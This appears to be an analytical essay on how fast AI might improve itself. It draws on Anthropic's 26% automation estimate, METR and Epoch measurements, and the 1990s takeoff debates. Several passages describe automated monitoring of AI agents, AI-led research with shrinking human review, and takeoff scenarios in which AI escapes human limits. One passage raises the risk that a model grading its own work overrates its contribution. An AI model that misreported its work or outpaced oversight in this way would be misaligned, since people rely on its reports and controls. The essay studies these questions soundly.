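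The researcher had made a mistake in all of these moments, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge also had to guess where the suggestions would have led, because nobody had tried them. And choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than choosing what to investigate, which Anthropic says people still do better.

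Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It argues that Claude could greatly speed up research without ever developing good research taste. That seems right, but by Amdahl's law the people who choose the research directions would eventually limit how fast the work goes.

People can no longer check everything that needs approval. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website.

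Monitoring of the agents has been automated further. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. The fourth stage has therefore arrived before the third for most individual actions. Agents take them without a person's permission, although people still approve the finished work.

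### Who rated the 26%

The best-known summary of all this is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. "Led" has a definition here. It comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal to track automation by listing the tasks that AI researchers do. Epoch's scale runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
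| 0, not used | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the driving |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

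To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. According to IT之家, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

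Anthropic thus used Claude to grade Claude's part in the work. A model could easily overrate its own contribution, especially if the records describe the agent's actions in more detail than the engineer's thinking. Anthropic describes the index as a prototype and acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent verification.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is also less dramatic than it sounds. A task counts as led only when it reaches level 4, and many tasks may have been just below that in February. Another jump could follow, since about two-thirds of the work was at level 3 in August. But even if every task reached level 4, a person would still supervise each one, so the initiator would not be an AI alone.

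Epoch AI also points out that AI systems may never need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and may make progress by methods that don't resemble human research. In either case, the percentage would be a poor guide to how close the AI is to working alone. An intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI that only helps people can already speed them up a lot.

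Outsiders have had trouble checking how much AI helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), found that AI had made research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

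Both statements could be true, since faster staff may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. The size of this effect is disputed. Anthropic estimated that staff would need to reach around 40 times normal productivity, roughly ten times the observed boost, to double overall progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about 5 times normal productivity would be enough. If Redwood is right, AI could double the pace of progress long before it can do without people.

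In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked how much faster research could become before it was fully automated.

METR later got much better access, including to private data. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed details it thought could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning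 threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Both men have products to promote, and neither forecast can be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%.

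Google DeepMind has published at least one measured case of an AI improving its own successor. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped to train Gemini, but a 1% gain is far too small to keep such a feedback loop going.

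### A long joint phase

Clemmensen was right in 1998 about the order of events. People and computers are improving AI together, each supplying what the other lacks, and no AI has yet done so without people. This joint phase had already begun by July 1998, when Clemmensen observed that computers were helping to develop the next generation of hardware and software, a trend he called fairly recent. He was wrong to expect one person to start the takeoff and finish it within weeks. The joint phase has so far involved thousands of people and lasted for years, as Sandberg expected.

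Yudkowsky was right that software would be easier to improve than brains, and the human share of the work is falling, as he predicted. But he expected AI to stall and then improve suddenly, whereas the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown steadily for years. This is evidence against the bottleneck he predicted. It isn't evidence against a later jump, because his model omits the people and money that have driven progress in the meantime. With enough outside help, an AI can keep improving while its own k is far below one. If k did reach one, the first sign might be that progress no longer slowed when people stopped working.

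## What would make the onset sudden, and what would make it gradual?

If people could stop working on AI without slowing its progress, each improvement would be making the next one easy enough for the AI to find. Clemmensen and Sandberg traced their disagreement to whether this can happen. Clemmensen gave three reasons why it might not: a discovery may be too small, it may need a lot of outside resources, or something else may limit how soon the next one can follow.

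Sandberg agreed, and added that one discovery might set off a cascade of others, but that every cascade eventually runs into constraints. The dispute is then about how far a cascade gets before that happens. An AI that makes itself a thousand times as efficient within weeks before hitting a limit has produced a spike, whereas one that stalls after a 30% gain and has to wait for a new chip factory is part of a swell.

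A single discovery would be enough to cause a sudden onset, without a long cascade, if everything else needed already existed. Clemmensen's favourite analogy describes this case.

### Supercooled water

In October 1997 Clemmensen explained that "singularity" was only a loose analogy, because the simplest equations for what he expected don't contain a mathematical singularity. He preferred to compare the internet's computers to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a slight disturbance makes it freeze at once. The missing software would be that disturbance.

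Such a stock of waiting resources is now called an overhang. A program can normally spread faster than a new kind of machine, because it can be copied over a network instead of built in a factory. Suppose a program needs one powerful computer to do a researcher's job. If somebody writes it when only one such computer exists, the number of artificial researchers can grow only as fast as the industry builds more computers. If somebody writes it ten years later, when a million exist, the number can go from one to a million within hours. Slower progress in software therefore makes takeoff more sudden, as long as hardware keeps improving.

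Supercooled water freezes only partly at first, because freezing releases heat that warms the rest of the water back up to its freezing point. If the water starts ten degrees Celsius below that point, only about an eighth of it can turn to ice before this happens, and the rest freezes no faster than the heat can escape. An overhang similarly allows one jump, whose size depends on how much has built up. After that, growth again depends on how fast people or machines can supply more.

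The biggest AI data centres of 2026 may hold an overhang even though they are already in use. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the Oxford research institute Forethought, point out that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that could train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies on the same machines. The number rises as models grow. By the usual rule, a company with a hundred times the computing power for training builds a model ten times as large and trains it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the company can run ten times as many copies.

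As soon as a company finished a model that could do AI research by itself, it could therefore run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson think these copies would probably equal millions of top researchers, but they also consider a much weaker start, in which the first such model might have to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, so in this case the copies might not even double the research effort.

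In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described another overhang, all the text already on the internet, which a machine could absorb as soon as it learned to read well. LLM developers have already used much of that text, but they did so over several generations of models, so progress came in a series of steps instead of one jump.

### Hanson and the "big wins"

An overhang explains one jump, but for a longer rise each improvement has to lead to others. Clemmensen's essay argued that this could happen in a superintelligence that was partly a computer. It said that people don't understand their own brains well enough to improve them but do understand computers. The superintelligence would understand computers too, so it could keep improving its computer part. A few months later, in September 1996, Hanson questioned whether each improvement would lead to others.

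Hanson compared this with the world economy. People understand the basics of how an economy works and can improve it, yet it doesn't grow explosively. Good changes are hard to find, and each usually makes only a minor difference. Clemmensen seemed to imagine a long series of "big wins" that were fairly easy to find.

Clemmensen accepted this description and said he based it on the previous 30 years, in which computers had doubled in capability every 18 months, or 20 times, for a millionfold improvement. Computer companies were already using each generation of machines to design the next. He regarded such companies as primitive ancestors of a superintelligence, but thought they were not focused enough on improving themselves or tightly integrated enough for runaway improvement.

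Hanson answered the same day. He expected the doubling to continue but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. He argued that companies would hire more researchers if doing so would greatly speed it up, and would pay more for high intelligence if it made a big difference. Good ideas were plentiful, he thought, and the main expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. How much of that work companies did depended on the size of the world market for computers. He concluded that AIs would raise the growth rate without causing a sudden burst.

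The argument from hiring is weaker than it looks. A company can't hire a thousand copies of its best engineer at any price, so salaries are weak evidence of what a thousand copies would achieve. Rivals also learn from a company's discoveries, so a researcher is worth less to the employer than to the industry.

Hanson was probably right about the grunge work, but this no longer clearly supports his conclusion. Anthropic takes a similar view of AI research and therefore expects a speed-up, because Claude can do much of this work. If trying out ideas is the main expense, a machine that does it cheaply could make a big difference. It would still need computers to run the experiments on, and the dispute is now mainly about these computers.

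### The objections of 1998

Two years later, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Most of the arguments still used about takeoff speed appear in these comments or in the discussion that followed in September 1998.

In his own comment, Hanson considered an engineer who works on making itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round goes a little faster than the last and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first round takes 100 days, the second takes about 99, the third about 98, and the whole infinite series about 28 years.

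Hanson objected that the task wouldn't stay equally hard, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable things early, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less, even though students also learn how to learn. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Moore's law had not sped up, even though engineers had worked with better and better computers for decades. Their design problems became harder as they became more capable.

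He also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. If every calculation suddenly takes half as long, the economy's output rises by, say, 10%. An economy that was growing by 3% a year then returns to 3% growth from that higher level. Growth stays higher only if the improvements continue.

Vinge argued for speed by analogy with evolution. Natural selection can test a design only by letting animals live or die. People can imagine what would happen, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster, and he expected computers to run such simulations much faster still. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved, brains or computers, get faster, and found that history didn't fit. Growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had hardly changed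 over the last century even though computers had become vastly faster.

Hal Finney, another subscriber, replied that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. Doubling their number adds only a tenth of a percent to the total when they do a thousandth of the thinking, but nearly doubles it when they do almost all of it. Hanson granted that this was plausible but noted that, with computing power growing at its usual pace, the total would still double only every two years or so. That would be revolutionary by historical standards but much slower than a takeoff of weeks. To go faster, the computers would have to speed up their own improvement.

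Yudkowsky had illustrated this case with computers as intelligent as people that take over the work of making computers faster. They need two years to double their speed. Thinking twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. But he pointed out that the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen as more people worked on it, and he didn't believe that twice as many researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to show how positive feedback works, and that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood.

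Max More doubted, for different reasons, that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He argued that even a very fast mind would need to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate. A community of researchers can already do as much thinking as one fast mind by dividing up the work, he noted, and this hadn't led people to a higher level of intelligence. He concluded that fast thinking wouldn't help much without better ideas about what intelligence is.

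Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, More thought it would change the world gradually, because it would need money and allies, and most organisations would still work at their old pace. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He expected a surge lasting years, decades or even centuries.

Vinge replied by referring back to the evolutionary analogy, and said that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one. The analogy contains a partial answer to More, since a fast mind can simulate an experiment instead of waiting for it. But this works only where people know the rules well enough to program them. They do for chess, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but drugs still need trials because nobody can yet simulate a patient well enough to replace them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI would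 speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development.

AI research falls in between. Its experiments are computer programs, so nobody has to grow cells or build a particle accelerator, but a large training run can still occupy thousands of chips for months. 80,000 Hours reports that, for this reason, few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible. More's objection has therefore held up well against a takeoff within hours, but it is less convincing against one that takes months.

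### How the feedback adds up

Bostrom put both sides of the argument into one formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. As an AI gets better at improving itself, optimisation power rises, which speeds up progress, as Clemmensen expected. As the easy improvements run out, recalcitrance rises, which slows progress, as Hanson expected. The formula divides optimisation power by recalcitrance, so the takeoff accelerates if optimisation power grows faster. The formula doesn't predict whether this will happen, because it contains no figures for either quantity.

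Economists who study innovation have a version of this idea that people can try to measure. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI does on a given set of computers, and let R be the total research effort put into the software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles each time R doubles. If r = 2, doubling R makes the software four times as efficient.

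Now suppose that AIs running on a fixed number of computers do all the research. Each time S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table starts from a first doubling of six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

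| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 8.1 months | 7 years | 27 years |

If r is exactly one, software keeps doubling every six months. If r is below one, the AIs still make progress, but each doubling takes longer than the last, while if r is above one, each takes less time. For r = 2, the doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months and so on, a geometric series in which even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, but the late doublings are so short that leaving them out hardly changes the total.

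Yudkowsky's 1998 illustration is the most extreme case of this model. Each doubling takes the same amount of work, which corresponds to an infinitely large r, and half as much time as the one before. The total time is therefore twice that of the first doubling, which is why his computers needed four years. If the first doubling takes six months, the minimum total is one year.

The feedback loop alone therefore can't produce Clemmensen's takeoff of hours if it begins at anything like the present pace. With r = 2, the first doubling would have to take about seven hours for the whole series to fit into one day. The model may underestimate the acceleration, because better software might make the AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, and each doubling could then take less than half as long as the one before. But a takeoff can't be shorter than its first doubling. A takeoff of hours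 would require either an overhang that made the first step enormous or a way of improving AI without long experiments and training runs.

An overhang could speed up the start without making it instantaneous. Eth and Davidson guess that once AIs can do all the research, the number of AIs might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. With r = 2, the whole series of doublings would then take three and a half to seven months.

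### Is r greater than one?

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, a compromise between two figures for LLMs. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The price of running a model of a given standard has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

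If the research workforce doubled every nine months over the same period, r would be 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. If it doubled every five months, r would be about 0.8. Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and find that software has probably improved faster than the workforce has grown. They conclude that r is probably above one and that progress would therefore accelerate.

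The estimate is uncertain because efficiency has improved at very different rates in different fields. It doubled every nine to 16 months in image recognition and, over a short period, every 25 days in the video game Dota. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds, nearly half the families had hardly improved in decades. Efficiency figures also leave out entirely new abilities, which Eth and Davidson consider more important, so the true r could be higher. But researchers had more and more computers to experiment with during these years, and some of the progress may be due to that. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of computers.

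The history of computer chips helps to answer one of Hanson's objections. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold. Investment doubled roughly 4.2 times and power about 20 times, which is nearly five doublings of power for each doubling of investment, so r was far above one. Yet Moore's law stayed steady, as Hanson had observed. In the model, this is because people did the research and their number didn't double whenever chip power did, so the feedback loop was never closed. Steady progress in the past is therefore compatible with later acceleration, though it doesn't show that the acceleration will come.

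Davidson and Tom Houlden extended the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They ran it many times with different assumptions, drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. If efficiency triples every year, three years of progress would take a company from ten million AI workers to 270 million, before counting any gain in their ability.

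The results depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated this limit partly by asking people to guess how much more efficient than a human brain a program could be. In a reply to readers, one of the two granted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in their model, so very large explosions deserved a higher probability. But a higher limit lengthens the rise only if r stays above one on the way there, and r may well fall as software nears the limit.

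### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

In the simple model, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. They may not if they have to share the same computers. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with no new chips, increases useful research by only 41% (a factor of the square root of two). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 2 this factor is exactly one, so the result is a steady doubling every six months instead of the simple model's explosion in 20 months.

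Nobody knows how severe this limit is. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress takes 40 times normal productivity, while Redwood Research estimates five times. If the same relationship holds at every scale, progress in the model accelerates only if r exceeds 5.3 by Anthropic's estimate or 2.3 by Redwood's. The first value is well above the range that Davidson and Houlden used, and the second is inside it but nearly twice the middle value. This calculation is rough because neither estimate was meant for this purpose, but it shows that a disagreement about computers can matter more than a disagreement about r.

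Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, so the fixed number of chips limits research much less. In the best case, it doesn't limit research at all, and the table above applies again.

How close AI research comes to the best case depends on which experiments researchers need. Testing a small model needs less computing power as software improves. But some techniques work well only in very large runs, as Davidson noted in 2026. A company that wants to test them at the size of its latest model will need larger tests as its models grow, so the number of useful tests may not rise at all.

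Training time is another limit. If a new generation takes three months to train and makes the software twice as efficient, the doubling time can't fall below three months, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson think algorithmic gains could shorten the training runs too. That is possible, but software that trains a model twice as efficiently can produce either an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

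Some improvements need little or no new training. Developers can change how they instruct a model, connect it to tools or fine-tune it on a small set of examples. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques like these often improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, though only on particular tasks. An AI could apply several of them within days. Progress could therefore be fast at first, then slow down once further gains depended on new training runs.

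Like software, chips and robots could create feedback loops. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, which run more AIs, which earn more revenue. If robots could build chip factories, power plants and other robots, the whole economy could grow in this way. Factories take much longer to build than programs, so how long people expect the takeoff to last depends largely on which loop they think matters most. According to 80,000 Hours, those who give most weight to software typically expect an intelligence explosion of three to 12 months, while those who give most weight to chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years.

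### Would the economy speed up first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from ordinary rates to a doubling within one year, without a four-year doubling first.

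Christiano expected a slow takeoff because before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already be extremely useful, so it would transform the economy first. He pointed out that "slow" is misleading, since AI would have large effects earlier than in a fast takeoff.

Sandberg had made much the same argument in September 1996. He thought superintelligence was very unlikely to arrive before human-level machines, or human-level machines before less intelligent ones, so people would learn about the dangers as successively better minds appeared. Clemmensen replied that this succession left out the machines' human partner, and that an experimenter trying to create a superintelligence would go straight on to improving the human and machine together.

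Yudkowsky gave a more general reply in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a long online discussion. He accepted that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, it was close to one but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower. An AI might similarly contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas and still earn very little.

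He also thought that laws and habits would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. He noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save little time, because approval and production cause most of the delay. A self-driving car earns nothing until officials allow it on the road. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI became powerful enough to ignore such obstacles, and then to end abruptly along with humanity.

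The two also disagreed about what chimpanzees imply for AI. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky returned to his older argument that small changes to a brain can have enormous effects. On this view, AI developers might come across such a change before weaker AI had time to double the economy.

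Since 2021, AI that still needs human supervision has earned a great deal of money, which supports Christiano on one point. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown four- to fivefold a year, somewhat faster than their computing power. Investors don't have to wait for a final breakthrough before AI brings in revenue, as they would if AI were like a reactor. But selling AI to programmers and offices falls far short of doubling world output in four years, and Yudkowsky's argument about laws and habits applies to most of the growth still needed.

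Robots could cover some of that distance. In a growth model from Epoch AI that 80,000 Hours describes, a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would raise economic growth to 30% a year, doubling the economy in about two years and eight months. If that doubling came before any doubling within a single year, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, even though no economy has ever grown so fast for long.

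Software could also reach superintelligence before the economy has grown much. The 20-month takeoff with r = 2 has no sudden jump or hidden threshold, and each doubling takes only somewhat less time than the last. But if it began while the world economy was growing by 3% a year, output would rise by only about 5% before it ended. If the resulting superintelligence then doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

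## How fast is AI progress accelerating, as measured?

Christiano's test cannot distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one until the world economy has doubled, which is far too late for a warning. Measurements of AI itself are available sooner. A steady trend would fit a gradual onset in which progress comes mostly from people and money. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, each improvement may be making the next one easier. In a local takeoff, one developer's results would leap far above everyone else's and stay there.

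A shrinking doubling time is hard to recognise early. In the returns model with r = 2, the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. An observer needs about three doublings to tell a trend from noise, and by then 13 of the 20 months have passed. With r = 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, a change that ordinary measurement error would hide.

Even a smooth record doesn't rule out a later threshold. Yudkowsky's k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings, and AI progresses 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would with people alone. If k starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 every half-year, progress goes from 1.4 to 3.3 times the human-only pace in the first two years. It reaches ten times that pace after three years, and half a year later k reaches one and progress no longer needs people. Although k rises steadily, a trend line fitted to the first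 two years would badly underestimate progress in the fourth.

### Time horizons

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's series of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty and does not measure how long the AI takes or how long it can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

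METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's horizon, the chance of success is

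p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

The curve is a simplification. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

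*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, put the best model's horizon at around 50 minutes. METR estimated at the time that horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of developers' computing budgets.

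The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is again a tenfold increase per year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The 50-minute and 27-hour horizons were measured on different tasks, so comparing them is not a reliable way to calculate the growth rate. The comparison gives five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figure. But the same method can give a badly wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks. Comparing that with 27 hours in November would suggest a doubling time of eight months and a sharp slowdown.

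The February figure was very uncertain because the older set had too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January prediction, but it is not a fair test of that prediction because the tasks were harder. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on the older set are unreliable. Replacing that set would take a lot of expert time, since having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks of 27 hours would take 2,700 hours.

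METR also changed its tasks in January. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old record, leaving out early ones such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, so growth rates from before and after the change don't cover quite the same history.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks alike changes every horizon by the same factor and does not change the growth rate. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR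 for the data.

Each doubling of task length may also not require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. Each doubling since then has probably needed a larger gain in ability, yet the doublings have come faster, so the acceleration may be greater than the doubling times suggest.

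These measurements all concern work that a computer can score. METR (2026) notes that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires judgement too, so the tenfold growth may not extend to the part of AI research that still most needs people.

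### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of these tests, and the tests differ in difficulty, so the method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results show how the two tests compare, which puts A and C on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

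Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate was 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line gives about 168 for that week, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or roughly five months, ahead. Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model ran from about 164 to 174, so the result was at the top of the range. The record followed a lull in which no model that Epoch scored between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Between those two records, the frontier rose at an annual rate of about 28 points, twice the trend. Two scores are weak evidence of a new trend, especially when companies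 choose their release dates.

The leap also did not leave Anthropic alone in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 by 17 November, eight days after its release. In a local takeoff, one developer should pull away from its rivals, but no developer has done so among public models.

The ECI rises in a straight line while METR's horizons grow exponentially, even though they measure many of the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Stretching the axis can turn a straight line into a curve, so either shape is weak evidence of whether progress is accelerating.

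A sudden change of slope is better evidence, because smoothly stretching the axis can't create one. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found one in both measures in 2024. Progress on the index became nearly twice as fast in April, and METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October. Progress can evidently speed up abruptly, but people caused most of this change by inventing a better way to train models, so it doesn't show that AI was improving itself. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

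### A second bend at one company?

In autumn 2026, METR assessed Anthropic and found evidence of a newer acceleration that AI may have caused. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate was that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

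In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent acceleration came from building a bigger model, which Anthropic can't repeat every few months. METR had considered and rejected a jump with no change of slope.

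Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That would be important evidence for an r above one, but outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. The data also cover only one year at one company, which is a short period for judging this effect.

The AI Futures Project calculates that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If this estimate is right, k is about 0.4 in the simple calculation above, so people still account for most of the progress. How soon k could reach one depends on how fast it is rising, which a single estimate can't show.

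### From ability to output

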